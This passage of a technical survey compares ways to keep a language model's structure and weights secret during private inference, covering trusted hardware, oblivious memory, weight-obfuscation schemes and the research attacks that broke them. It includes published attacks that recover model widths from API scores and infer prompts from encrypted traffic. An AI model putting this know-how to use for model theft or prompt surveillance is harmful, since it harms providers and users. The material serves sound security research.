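In one of Rho and colleagues' runs with Llama 2 7B, the text began as rough English and collapsed into the token "MS" repeated over and over. Its perplexity of 12.67 would not have revealed the problem on its own. They reduce the damage with the polynomial $3x^2-2x^3$, which pushes values near 0 or 1 closer to them. In the example, the result becomes about $[1.99, 4.94]$. They also reorder the vocabulary so that tokens with similar meanings sit next to each other, because most of the stray weight falls on neighbouring tokens. Fine-tuning the model to consider fewer tokens at each step also helps, but it deliberately changes what the model writes. They ran all these experiments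 without encryption and expect encrypted results to be similar.

None of these errors comes from hiding the model's architecture, so a provider that has accepted the approximations to protect the prompt would lose no more exactness by hiding the architecture too.

### What Talaria's test establishes

To test Talaria's output, Huang and colleagues generated each answer with and without Talaria, using the same model, tokenizer, random seed and deterministic sampler. The tokens matched 100% on all four datasets. Similarity of meaning, a second measure, was 1.00, but this adds no information because identical texts always have the same meaning.

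The paper describes the responses as identical "bit-for-bit". This is true of the text, since the same tokens always produce the same text. But matching text doesn't establish that the numbers inside the model matched, because most small errors don't change which token scores highest. The test would be more convincing if it had compared the scores directly, or if the paper had reported how many prompts were used and how long the answers were.

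Their argument for exactness is algebraic. Talaria's trusted machine adds a mask before the GPU multiplies by the weights, and subtracts the mask's effect afterwards. With exact numbers, this gives back the original product. Floating-point numbers are rounded after every operation, however, so adding a large number and subtracting it again can lose information. In 32-bit floating point,

$$0.1 + 10{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 0.099609375$$

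because numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart in that format. In BF16 they are 64 apart, and the answer is 0.

Whole numbers that wrap around don't have this problem. With a modulus of 100, adding a mask of 95 to 7 gives 102, which wraps around to 2. Subtracting 95 from 2 gives −93, which wraps around to the original 7.

Huang and colleagues don't state which kind of arithmetic their experiments used. They assume whole numbers that wrap around in their privacy analysis, but real numbers in their analysis of the weights. If the experiments used floating point, larger masks would cause larger rounding errors. By their bound, the provider's chance of telling two inputs apart depends on how far apart the inputs are compared with the range of the mask. For two inputs of 4,096 numbers that differ by 1 in every position, keeping the provider's chance of guessing correctly below 50.05% requires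 masks that range up to about 2 million in either direction. Many 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so the GPU would often receive 0.1 as 0.125.

This bound also assumes that the entries of a mask are independent, which isn't true of Talaria's. Still, it shows that in floating point, larger masks hide more of the prompt but make the answer less exact. Perfect token agreement could occur if the masks were small, the format was precise or the answers were short. It would be surprising for long answers in BF16, where Yuan and colleagues saw most answers diverge after much smaller disturbances.

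### The price of exact arithmetic

A provider can avoid rounding differences by using a model that works only with whole numbers. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, even when it wraps around, so batch size, GPU type and padding no longer affect the sums.

Masking such a model the way Talaria does would require more GPU work. If the inputs and weights are 8-bit numbers and a sum has 4,096 terms, the result fits in 32 bits. The mask has to range over all 32 bits to hide the input fully, so the GPU receives 32-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. It can split each into four 8-bit pieces and multiply each piece by the weights separately, which takes about four times as many multiplications.

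Encryption can be exact in the same sense. *CipherFormer* uses garbled circuits and the BFV encryption scheme, both of which compute exactly with whole numbers. Most of the accuracy it lost on IMDB therefore probably came from the simplified attention and the 20-bit format, and very little from the cryptography. Before the optimisations, classifying one Yelp review of up to 128 words took 21.9 seconds of preparation, 7.6 seconds online and about 420 MB of traffic in total. Computing individual steps exactly also required a larger circuit, with about 56,300 AND gates for 100 attention scores when the division was included and 16,200 when it was not.

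An exact whole-number protocol reproduces the whole-number model, which may differ from the floating-point model that the provider normally sells. If the provider already serves the whole-number version to its other customers, the client gets the same outputs as they do. Otherwise, the provider must either change its model or reproduce floating-point arithmetic inside the protocol.

A garbled circuit can reproduce floating-point arithmetic, but it becomes much larger. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, and the simple method that multiplies two 8-bit numbers with 120 AND gates needs about 1,130 to multiply two 24-bit numbers. The multiplications alone would take about 290 TB of garbled data per token for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimates, compared with 38 TB for the complete 8-bit version. Aligning, adding and rounding the numbers would add to that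 total.

At 10 gigabits per second, the provider would need 2.7 days to send 290 TB. If it also used a universal circuit to hide the wiring, the data would grow to about 37 PB, which would take almost a year to send for each token.

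## Measurements of trusted hardware that hides code

A trusted execution environment (TEE) computes on ordinary numbers, so it needs neither approximations nor encrypted arithmetic. The provider loads its whole model, code included, into the isolated hardware. The client checks the hardware through attestation and sends its prompt over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, so the provider can't read the prompt. The client receives only the answer, so it doesn't see the model's operations or sizes. Talaria uses a TEE for part of each layer but leaves the structure visible.

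### Checking code that the client can't read

Attestation gives the client a signed hash, a fingerprint of the software that the hardware has loaded. To learn what the software does, the client has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the same hash. A provider that keeps its code secret can't allow this, so the client can't tell whether the code leaks the prompt.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a prototype private chat system, built at Stanford, that had a similar problem. It ran on confidential GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure's virtual machines included closed-source code, so users had to trust Azure as well as the chip makers. To avoid trusting Azure, they would need virtual-machine code that anyone can inspect, or their own.

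One solution is a sandbox. The client inspects and attests a small public program, which then decrypts the provider's secret code and runs it without network access. The secret code receives the prompt and can return only an answer, which the public program encrypts for the client.

The secret code could still leak the prompt through timing. Suppose it streams a 100-token answer and chooses a short or a long pause before each token. A provider watching the encrypted traffic would receive 100 bits, enough to identify about six tokens of the prompt. The sandbox can prevent this by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate. *SGX-LKL* (2019) describes a system that uses dummy packets to do this between trusted machines and also randomises where it stores data on disk. The system added 21% overhead when protecting the training of a TensorFlow model.

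The secret code might also store one client's prompt and later reveal it to a provider posing as another client. To prevent this, the sandbox has to erase its memory after each conversation and keep clients separate. The provider then can't process several clients' prompts in one batch.

A provider could keep its settings secret instead of its code. Inference software commonly reads the number of layers, their widths and the activation function from a settings file. If the provider published the software and encrypted the settings and weights, the client could inspect every instruction without learning the design. This works only for designs the software supports, so a provider with a new kind of operation would have to add it to the public code.

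The remaining option is the outside auditor mentioned earlier, who would sign the hash of the approved code. An audit adds no time per token, but every update needs a new audit, and the auditor may miss a well-hidden leak.

### Overhead on confidential GPUs

Biderman and his colleagues used an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode and an AMD processor that ran the server software in its own TEE. The two chips encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU computes on unencrypted data at normal speed. Most of the added time comes from the encrypted link, which the processor uses each time it starts an operation on the GPU or moves data. The overhead is therefore smaller when each operation involves more arithmetic.

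| Model size | Test | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | About 8,000 input tokens | Under 1% added latency |
| 32 billion | 256 input and 48 output tokens, averaged over batch sizes | 0.3% in queries per second |
| 8 billion | Batches of 4 to 16 | 4.6% slowdown |
| 3 billion | 256 input and 48 output tokens, averaged over batch sizes | 22% in queries per second |
| 3 billion | Batches of 4 to 16 | 28.5% slowdown |

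Attestation added another 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, or 3–10% of a one-minute conversation. Biderman and colleagues also found that overhead rose significantly at batch sizes of 32 and above, which they consider unusual for interactive chat, so the figure of under 1% is for favourable conditions. A mixture-of-experts model might have a higher overhead than its total size suggests, because it does relatively little arithmetic per token. With 5.1 billion active parameters, gpt-oss-120b could have an overhead closer to those of the smaller models in the table.

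Biderman and colleagues used open models, but the hardware does the same work whether or not the code is secret. A provider that already runs its whole model in a TEE can therefore hide the structure from a remote client with almost no additional overhead. By comparison, fully homomorphic encryption makes a forward pass 10,000 to 20,000 times slower, by the earlier estimate. The TEE also shouldn't change the output, since the GPU does the same calculations in the same number format. With the same software and batch, the output should match bit for bit, although the benchmark measured only speed.

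These figures don't include hiding memory accesses or timing. A remote client can't see which memory addresses the model uses, but it can time the answer. Whoever operates the machine may be able to see both.

### What memory addresses reveal

Encrypting memory hides its contents but not the addresses a program reads and writes. *OBFUSCURO* (Ahmad, Joe and colleagues, 2019) describes how this affects Intel SGX, a TEE that runs a program in a protected region called an enclave. The operating system manages the enclave's memory pages, so it can record which ones the program uses. An attacker can also infer the program's path from the processor's branch predictor, which guesses the next instruction. According to *DR.SGX* (2017), other software on the machine can also infer an enclave's data through shared caches, which hold recently used data.

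The memory addresses a model accesses may expose the prompt to a provider that operates the machine, because looking up a token's embedding reads that token's row of the table, and a mixture-of-experts model reads the weights of the chosen experts. If the client operates the machine, the addresses may expose the model's structure to it. An outside cloud company that operates the machine could learn either secret and pass it on.

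Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, explain how an attacker can recover a network's structure from the memory addresses the processor uses. Suppose the processor writes 784 numbers to memory and then reads one of them back. The attacker can tell that a layer with 784 outputs has finished and the next has begun. If the processor also read 614,656 weights for the finished layer, that layer was probably fully connected, because 784 × 784 is 614,656. In simulations of four small image networks, the addresses left only one to eight possible structures. The attacker could train each one and keep the most accurate.

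### Oblivious memory on a custom chip

Oblivious memory, or oblivious RAM (ORAM), hides which memory address a program accesses. A common version, Path ORAM, stores encrypted blocks of data in a binary tree and assigns each block to a random leaf. Suppose block D is assigned to leaf 11 in a tree with four leaves. To read D, the controller fetches every block on the path from the root to leaf 11. It then assigns D to a new random leaf, such as 10, re-encrypts the blocks and writes the path back, with D in a node that the old and new paths share. An observer sees the controller read and rewrite a random path, whichever block the program requested.

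*HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) combines ORAM with a custom processor. The provider encrypts its program for the chip, and the client, who has the chip, can run the program on any input. The client learns the outputs and a fixed limit on the running time.

ORAM doesn't hide the timing of memory accesses, which also differs between programs, so HOP's chip follows a fixed schedule. For example, if the schedule allows one memory access after every four arithmetic steps and a program needs memory after only two, the chip adds two dummy steps. During a long run of arithmetic, it adds dummy memory accesses. In the real chip, an ORAM access takes 3,000 cycles, and the schedule gives arithmetic and memory equal time. Nayak and colleagues prove that dummy work then takes at most half of all cycles. The chip also has 512 KB of private memory for data that the program uses repeatedly.

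Nayak and colleagues built HOP on a reprogrammable chip and tested seven small programs, including binary search, sorting and part of a compression algorithm. The programs ran 8 to 76 times slower than on an unprotected processor. Without the schedule and private memory, they could run about 10,000 times slower. Decompressing two files with bzip2, a more realistic program, took 8 and 17 times as long. In those runs, the researchers stopped timing when decompression finished, so the figures exclude the wait until the fixed time limit.

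GhostRider protects a program's data but treats the program itself as public. HOP took about twice as long as GhostRider on programs with unpredictable memory accesses, such as binary search. On programs with predictable accesses, such as adding up a list, GhostRider was about as fast as an unprotected processor, so hiding the program accounted for nearly all of HOP's slowdown. A dense language model resembles the predictable programs because it reads the same weights in the same order for every token.

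HOP's prototype is too small for such a model. Its ORAM holds 4 GB, while the weights of Llama 3 8B take up 16 GB. Even with enough memory, reading those weights in 64-byte blocks would take 250 million accesses. Each access, together with the arithmetic that the schedule pairs with it, takes 6,000 cycles, so one token would take at least five hours at the prototype's 79.3 MHz. A faster chip would shorten this, but it would still have to fetch nearly all the weights through ORAM.

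### The same idea on an ordinary processor

Obfuscuro provides similar protection on Intel SGX, which millions of computers already had by 2019. SGX gives an enclave no private memory like HOP's, so the system described by Ahmad and colleagues also has to disguise the ORAM controller's own memory accesses. It works as follows:

1. A compiler cuts the program into 64-byte blocks of code, the smallest unit that an attacker can distinguish by watching the cache.
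2. The controller fetches the next block through ORAM and copies it to a fixed location, where the processor runs it.
3. Each block makes exactly one data access, also through ORAM and a fixed location.
4. After the program finishes, dummy blocks keep running until the total reaches a preset number.

Obfuscuro slowed small test programs by a factor of 83 on average. According to a simulation, keeping part of the controller's data in processor registers would reduce this to 51. Obfuscuro slowed encryption with the OpenSSL library by a factor of 16 to 57. *DR.SGX* gives a maximum slowdown of about 220 times for Obfuscuro.

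The slowdown would be far higher for a language model. The controller finds a block without revealing which one by scanning a list with an entry for every block in memory. The weights of Llama 3 8B would fill 250 million blocks, so the controller would have to scan the list 250 million times for each token. At ten billion entries per second, this would take about 72 days. A controller could avoid the full scan by storing the list in smaller oblivious memories, as some other ORAM designs do.

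### A small secure chip

*OBSCURE* (Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues) uses a much simpler chip, with less than 1.3 KB of working memory, not counting its encryption circuits. The client's computer runs a public interpreter and stores every intermediate value encrypted. For each step, it sends the chip a few encrypted instructions and their encrypted inputs. The chip decrypts them, does the calculation and returns an encrypted result. Each encrypted value has a label recording the step and run that produced it, so the client can't swap values to see what changes.

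White-box mode, one of OBSCURE's two modes, hides the instructions within each step and the constants, such as a neural network's weights, but lets the client see which steps feed into which. Mercadier and colleagues list trained neural networks among the programs whose structure isn't sensitive, and they used this mode for a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

Full mode also hides the connections. It gives every layer of the program the same number of steps and puts a network of switches between layers. A Beneš network, the standard design, can put eight values in any order using five rows of four two-value switches. For 4,096 values, it needs 23 rows of 2,048 switches, or about 47,000 switches. If the chip rearranges eight values at a time instead of two, it needs roughly a twelfth as many steps. Programs often use the same value more than once, so OBSCURE adds a chain of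 copying steps and a second switching network. The client still learns the program's maximum width and depth.

The extra factor grows with the logarithm of the program's width instead of its total size, so this method adds less overhead than a general universal circuit for long, narrow programs. But such a small chip would be too slow for a language model even in white-box mode. If each request covered ten multiply-adds and the chip answered a million requests per second, which is probably optimistic, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 13 minutes per token, not counting the time OBSCURE adds to hide connections.

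### Using the regularity of neural networks

Full ORAM is wasteful for a neural network, which reads nearly all its weights in a predictable order. Liu and colleagues' defence therefore disguises only the boundaries between layers. Shortly before a layer ends, the processor secretly shuffles a small group of memory addresses around the boundary and adds dummy reads and writes. It also scrambles the layout of the whole memory once before the network runs.

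Shuffling up to 64 addresses at each boundary increased memory accesses by 4.5% on average across the four simulated networks, and shuffling up to 512 increased them by 39%. The number of structures consistent with what the attacker saw rose by many orders of magnitude. The overhead was lower for larger networks because the shuffled group was a smaller part of each layer.

For the same reason, small groups would hide little about a language model. One feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 8B has 58.7 million entries. An attacker who could locate both ends of that matrix to within 512 addresses would know its size to within about 0.002%. Model widths are often multiples of 1,024, which would help narrow it down further. The provider would need much larger groups, which would increase the overhead.

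Padding the model to a public template may work better, because every model that fits would then use the same addresses. Doubling every width would quadruple the matrix work, which is still a smaller increase than HOP's smallest slowdown. The embedding lookup needs separate treatment because its address depends on the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, reading the whole embedding table at each lookup would add about 1 GB, or 7%, to the weights read per token. A mixture-of-experts model would also have to read every expert or select them through ORAM. These are estimates from data sizes, and a timed test on a confidential GPU could give a different result.

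### Trust in the manufacturer

The theorem that rules out a perfect general obfuscator doesn't apply to trusted hardware, because the client never has a complete program that it can read and run without the chip. Nayak and colleagues prove that HOP reveals only a program's outputs and its time limit if the chip's key stays secret. Programs also run much faster with trusted hardware than with purely cryptographic obfuscation. HOP evaluates an 80-bit point function in under a millisecond, while a purely cryptographic obfuscator takes about 180 seconds.

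In return, both parties have to trust the manufacturer. With HOP, if the manufacturer reveals the chip's key, it exposes the provider's program. Biderman and colleagues trust NVIDIA and AMD to make sound chips and firmware and to protect the keys that sign attestations.

The security arguments also exclude many physical attacks. HOP's doesn't cover power measurement or deliberately caused faults, Obfuscuro's doesn't cover physical attacks such as power measurement, and OBSCURE's holds only if nobody can tamper with the chip. Mercadier and colleagues argue that a simple chip is easier to protect than a full processor, whose complexity leads to vulnerabilities.

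In 2025, academic researchers defeated protections in Intel and AMD server TEEs by placing an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. In some cases, they also extracted keys used for attestation. Such a physical attack could expose the model's weights and structure to a client who has the machine, or the prompt to a provider who has it. A provider could also use a stolen attestation key to pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine TEE.

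## Attacks on cheaper obfuscation, and what outputs and timing reveal

A provider can also disguise a model without relying on a cryptographic proof or putting all of it in trusted hardware. Developers add decoys, rename operations or scramble the weights, then test whether an attacker can undo the disguise. These methods add far less overhead than cryptography, but the evidence for their security comes from tests against particular attacks, and later attacks have often done better.

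Every method, including those with proofs, lets the client see the answer and measure how long it took. Both the answer and the timing can reveal details of the model, even if the provider hides the computation perfectly.

### Decoys for a computation graph

Companies sometimes send a model's computation graph to a specialist firm, which rearranges the operations so that they run faster. The firm normally has to see the whole graph. Gao, Haghifam and colleagues, in *PROTEUS* (2024), describe a way to hide the real graph among fakes:

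1. The owner cuts the graph at random into pieces of similar size, usually with 8 to 16 operations each.
2. For each piece, the owner generates about 20 decoys. A neural network that has learned from real graphs draws the wiring, and a constraint solver fills in operations that fit together.
3. The firm optimises every piece without knowing which ones are real.
4. The owner discards the decoys and joins the real pieces.

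In the test on BERT, there were 16 real pieces with 21 candidates for each, or about $10^{21}$ possible graphs. Gao and colleagues then trained a classifier to spot decoys. It rejected 91% of BERT's decoys without rejecting a real piece, which left about

$$(1 + 0.09\times20)^{16} \approx 1.4\times10^{7}$$

possible graphs. For an image network called Inception, it rejected only 23% of the decoys and left about $10^{23}$. Language models were harder to disguise in general. The classifier rejected 86–91% of the decoys for three language models and 12–45% for six image networks.

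The quality of the decoys makes a large difference. When Gao and colleagues filled them with random operations, the classifier left only three possible graphs for BERT and one for ResNet. People did worse than the classifier. When 13 machine-learning researchers sorted 20 graphs into real and fake, they were right 52% of the time, close to chance.

Fourteen million graphs isn't many for a computer to check. The classifier also judged each piece separately. BERT repeats the same kind of layer, so its real pieces should resemble one another more than the decoys do. An attacker who looked for repeated patterns could probably rule out many more combinations.

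The method adds little running time. The reassembled model was 8% slower on average with one compiler and 2% slower with another than a model the firm had optimised as a whole, because an optimiser can't merge operations that fall in different pieces. The output stays the same apart from small numerical differences.

These figures don't apply to private inference, because the owner removes the decoys before the model runs. To fool a client during inference, the provider would have to keep the decoys and compute every candidate, which would take roughly 21 times as much work. It would also have to hide which result it used next, because a client who could see this would ignore the decoys.

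### Disguised models on phones

An app that runs a model on a phone gives the phone's owner the whole program. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) presents a tool that makes such a program harder to read by renaming layers, moving their parameters into generated code, and adding layers and shortcuts that don't affect the result. The paper reports no increase in response time.

The phone still has to carry out the right operations on the right weights. *DynaMO* (2024) describes a tool that monitors disguised models while they run. The tool extracted almost 99% of the weights and correctly classified nearly all the disguised operations. Renaming and extra layers therefore protect mainly against someone who reads the stored file without running it.

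*NeurObfuscator* (2021) defends against an attacker who can't read the program but can observe the hardware, for example by counting memory accesses. The tool splits some layers into branches, widens others and changes which operations the hardware combines. On ResNet-18, it produced a layer sequence that differed from the real one by 44 layers but computed the same function and took only 2% longer to run. The protection depends on the attacker seeing only indirect traces, and the client in an interactive protocol has much better information.

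### Disguised weights

Researchers have tested disguises for weights more thoroughly. In a common arrangement, the provider puts its model on the user's device. The device's GPU does the large multiplications with disguised weights, while a small TEE computes the remaining steps and corrects the GPU's results. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and wants a copy of the model that works about as well as the original.

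The correction has to take much less time than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. Many designers therefore chose simple disguises, such as reordering a matrix's columns or multiplying each column by a secret number. The matrix in the Talaria example has columns $(2,0)$ and $(1,3)$. Multiplying them by 5 and 2 and then swapping them gives $(2,6)$ and $(10,0)$. This changes the numbers but not the columns' directions, so $(2,6)$ still points in the same direction as $(1,3)$.

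*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that these directions reveal the weights. Providers often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes the direction of each column only slightly. An attacker who has the public model can therefore match each disguised column to its original. The attack recovered the column order with over 99% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues used it against five published schemes, on versions of BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT. The attacker also had less than 1% of the original training data. On a sentiment test with GPT-2 XL, the stolen copies and the unprotected model were both right about 95% of the time. An attacker with the same data but no access to the private weights reached 67%.

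When Wang and colleagues trained a copy directly from the disguised weights, without first matching the columns, the copy did little better than guessing. The earlier schemes' designers had used this kind of test to show that their schemes worked, so they had some reason to trust them.

Two groups responded with stronger disguises. Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which adds multiples of a secret vector to the columns to change their directions. Against ArrowCloak, their own attack gained only 10% in accuracy over an attacker without the weights. They also argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounts to solving learning with errors (LWE), a problem whose difficulty some cryptographic obfuscators rely on. Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO*, also report breaking earlier schemes. Their alternative adds a mask to every weight. The masks form a low-rank matrix (the product of two thin matrices),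 so the TEE can remove their effect quickly.

Researchers broke both ArrowCloak and LoRO within about a year. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied schemes that disguise a weight matrix by changing a few entries, adding a low-rank mask, scaling the columns or reordering them. They proved that every efficient combination of these four steps fits one general formula, then attacked both that formula and five published schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO. The stolen copies averaged 90–91% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected models and 62.5% for attackers without the weights.

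Regularly changing the secret keys, a common precaution, can make this attack easier. Each change gives the attacker another obfuscated version of the same weights, and the attacker learns more by comparing several versions than from a single one.

Both studies tested only models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and in every case the attacker could compare the private model with the public one it came from. If a provider had trained its model from scratch, the attacker would have no public columns to match.

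### Speed against protection

In the table, time is relative to a system that divides the work in the same way but doesn't protect the weights. The attack columns show the stolen copy's accuracy divided by that of an attacker without the weights, so 1.00 means the disguised weights gave the attacker no benefit. The two studies' figures for unprotected weights differ because the studies used different models. A dash marks a figure missing from these tests.

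| Protection | Time | 2025 attack | 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| TSQP (scales weights) | 1.01–1.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| TransLinkGuard (reorders columns) | – | 1.68 | 1.45 |
| ShadowNet (scales and reorders) | 1.34–1.39 | 1.67 | – |
| LoRO (adds a low-rank mask) | – | – | 1.45 |
| ArrowCloak (adds a vector, scales and reorders) | 1.42–1.50 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| Zhou and colleagues' new scheme | – | – | 1.00 |
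| Whole model in the TEE | 3.42–5.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TSQP adds almost no time but barely protected against either attack. ArrowCloak resisted the first attack but requires more work in the TEE, where removing the disguise takes about 41% of the total time. Keeping the whole model in the TEE defeats both attacks, but GPT-2 XL then takes 23.3 seconds per input, compared with 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak.

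The masks that Saini and colleagues attacked follow the same pattern. For Llama 3 8B, computing the effect of a fresh mask takes the TEE more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over 2 seconds per token. Masks built from ten precomputed vectors take 0.23 milliseconds per layer, but an attacker can filter them out. Storing more vectors doesn't solve the problem on a small TEE, because one with 128 MB of memory has room for at most 56 per layer, while the inputs it masks contain 14,336 numbers each.

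Two recent designs may avoid this trade-off. Zhou and colleagues' new scheme mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. It ran one layer of BERT in 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak, and on average their attack gained nothing from the disguised weights. However, they tested the scheme only against an attack designed for older ones, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. Even that attack produced one copy that was 31% more accurate than an outsider's.

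Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *SLIM* (2026), keep the data disguised through several consecutive layers, so the TEE is needed less often. They report strong security and speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier schemes. Zhou and colleagues broke ArrowCloak but didn't attack SLIM, so its security hasn't yet been tested in the same way.

The trade-off is partly a result of slow hardware. All these researchers assumed that the attacker can read the GPU. A provider with a confidential GPU doesn't need to disguise the weights inside it, and measured slowdowns for such GPUs were below 30%.

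### How far this carries over to structure

None of these schemes hides a model's structure. Reordering, scaling and mixing leave a matrix the same size, and the GPU must still be told which matrices to multiply. Zhou et al. and Saini et al. both assume the attacker knows the architecture from the start, so their results don't measure the overhead of hiding it.

The attacks on weights suggest that obfuscation that takes little computation would also be easy to break if it were used to hide a model's structure. Those attacks worked because attackers could compare private models with public ones. Attackers could compare structures in the same way, because published designs have so much in common.

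A model's design also contains much less information to hide than its weights do. Suppose a provider chose among 100 widths, 100 depths, 10 activation functions and 10 layer arrangements. That makes a million possible designs, and 20 bits are enough to specify one. A disguise that leaked one new bit about the design in each run would reveal it after 20 runs.

### Working out the width from the scores

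Now suppose the provider hides the computation perfectly, and the client sees only the output. If that output includes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the client can calculate the width of the model's hidden state. The last matrix turns $d$ numbers into a much longer list of scores, so every list is a combination of the same $d$ patterns. With a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, for example:

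$$[a,b]\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} = [a,\;b,\;a+b]$$

The third score is always the sum of the first two. However many lists the client collects, it finds only two independent patterns and concludes that the width is 2. For a width of 4,096, the client needs slightly more than 4,096 lists from different prompts.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this with commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The providers' APIs returned only a few top scores, but customers could raise the scores of chosen tokens. By doing this repeatedly, the researchers could reconstruct complete lists of scores. For under 20 dollars, they recovered the last matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, in a mathematically equivalent form, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but didn't publish it, and estimated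 that recovering that model's last matrix would cost under 2,000 dollars.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same property to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They put the cost at under 1,000 dollars. OpenAI and Google made the attack harder by changing their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them.

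Padding with zeros doesn't prevent this kind of attack. If the provider widens the hidden state in the example from two numbers to three by adding a zero, the scores stay the same, and the client still counts two patterns. The provider would have to add a third pattern to the scores, which changes them slightly. It could keep the change small enough that the text almost never differed, but the output would no longer match the original bit for bit.

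Returning only text avoids the leak without extra computation, but customers lose the scores. Some encrypted systems would make the leak worse. For example, Kanpak and Unat considered letting the client decrypt all the scores and choose each token itself, which would also reveal the model's width.

A client that receives only text can estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times. Measuring a probability of 50% to within about one percentage point takes around 2,500 samples. This gives a rough estimate of one of the perhaps 100,000 probabilities in a single list, and counting the patterns takes thousands of much more precise lists.

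*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) showed that a typical model's scores also lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. The normalisation step before the last matrix causes this, and the ellipse differs from model to model. Someone who knows a model's ellipse can check whether a set of scores came from that model. This check doesn't reveal the design of an unknown model.

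### Recognising a model by its answers

Output text can also reveal which known model produced it. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025) trained a classifier on language models' replies to carefully chosen prompts. With as few as eight prompts, the classifier distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues assume that their attacker uses such fingerprinting to find the public model that a private one was fine-tuned from. A client that recognises the public model can look up its layers, widths and activation function, which fine-tuning usually leaves unchanged. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the client recognises the model from answers it is supposed to receive. A provider with a new architecture is less exposed, since no public model shares it.

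### Response time and traffic

Response time gives a rough idea of a model's size. By the earlier estimate, an H100 takes about 5 milliseconds per token to read the weights of Llama 3 8B. Adding four layers to the model's 32 would increase that by about half a millisecond.

Network delays vary much more than that, but a client can average them out. If the delay varies independently by about 10 milliseconds from token to token, the average over 10,000 tokens is accurate to about 0.1 milliseconds. Adding random delays of a similar size would therefore only make the client collect more data.

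Inferring a model's design from timing is harder. The client rarely knows which GPUs the provider uses, how many of them share the work or how many other clients' requests are in the batch. A deep, narrow model can also take as long as a shallow, wide one, and a mixture-of-experts model's timing reflects only the weights it uses for each token. Timing is more useful for testing a design the client already suspects.

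The clearest measurements of leakage from traffic concern prompts. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied encrypted connections to 28 language models. They found that an observer on the network could use the size and timing of packets to recognise conversations about a chosen topic, often with near-perfect accuracy. Adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting fake packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

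The provider can remove these clues by sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate, as in the sandbox described earlier. Padding each token's packet by 100 bytes adds only 100 KB to a 1,000-token answer. The delay matters more, because the interval between packets has to be long enough for the slowest token. If most tokens take 20 milliseconds and the slowest takes 50, the answer takes about two and a half times as long.

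Hiding the length of the answer from an observer takes longer still. With a public limit of 1,000 tokens, the provider has to send dummy messages for another 900 intervals after a 100-token answer, although the client can start reading at once. The GPU can work for other clients during this time, so the provider needs little extra computing power. In an interactive protocol, the dummy messages would have to be full-sized ciphertexts, which would add much more traffic.

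### What expensive methods can still protect

Some design choices don't affect the output. With exact arithmetic, for example, no series of prompts can distinguish shared key-value heads from separate but identical copies. If the provider hides the computation and fixes the response time, the client can't learn which version it is using.

Other design choices, such as the number of layers and heads, the activation function and the number of experts per token, change the answers but are hard to identify from them. A client could train candidate models and compare their answers, but differences in training data and weights would probably obscure the effect of these choices. Obfuscation, encrypted inference or trusted hardware could keep them secret from a client that receives only text.

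No such method can hide several details from the client. A client can estimate how random the sampling rule is by repeating a prompt, and can find the context limit by sending longer and longer prompts. If it encodes its own prompt, it also needs the vocabulary. It can also train an imitation on the answers, as the attackers without access to the weights did in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Their copies were much less accurate than the originals, but those attackers had less than 1% of the training data, and a client can pay for more answers to train on.
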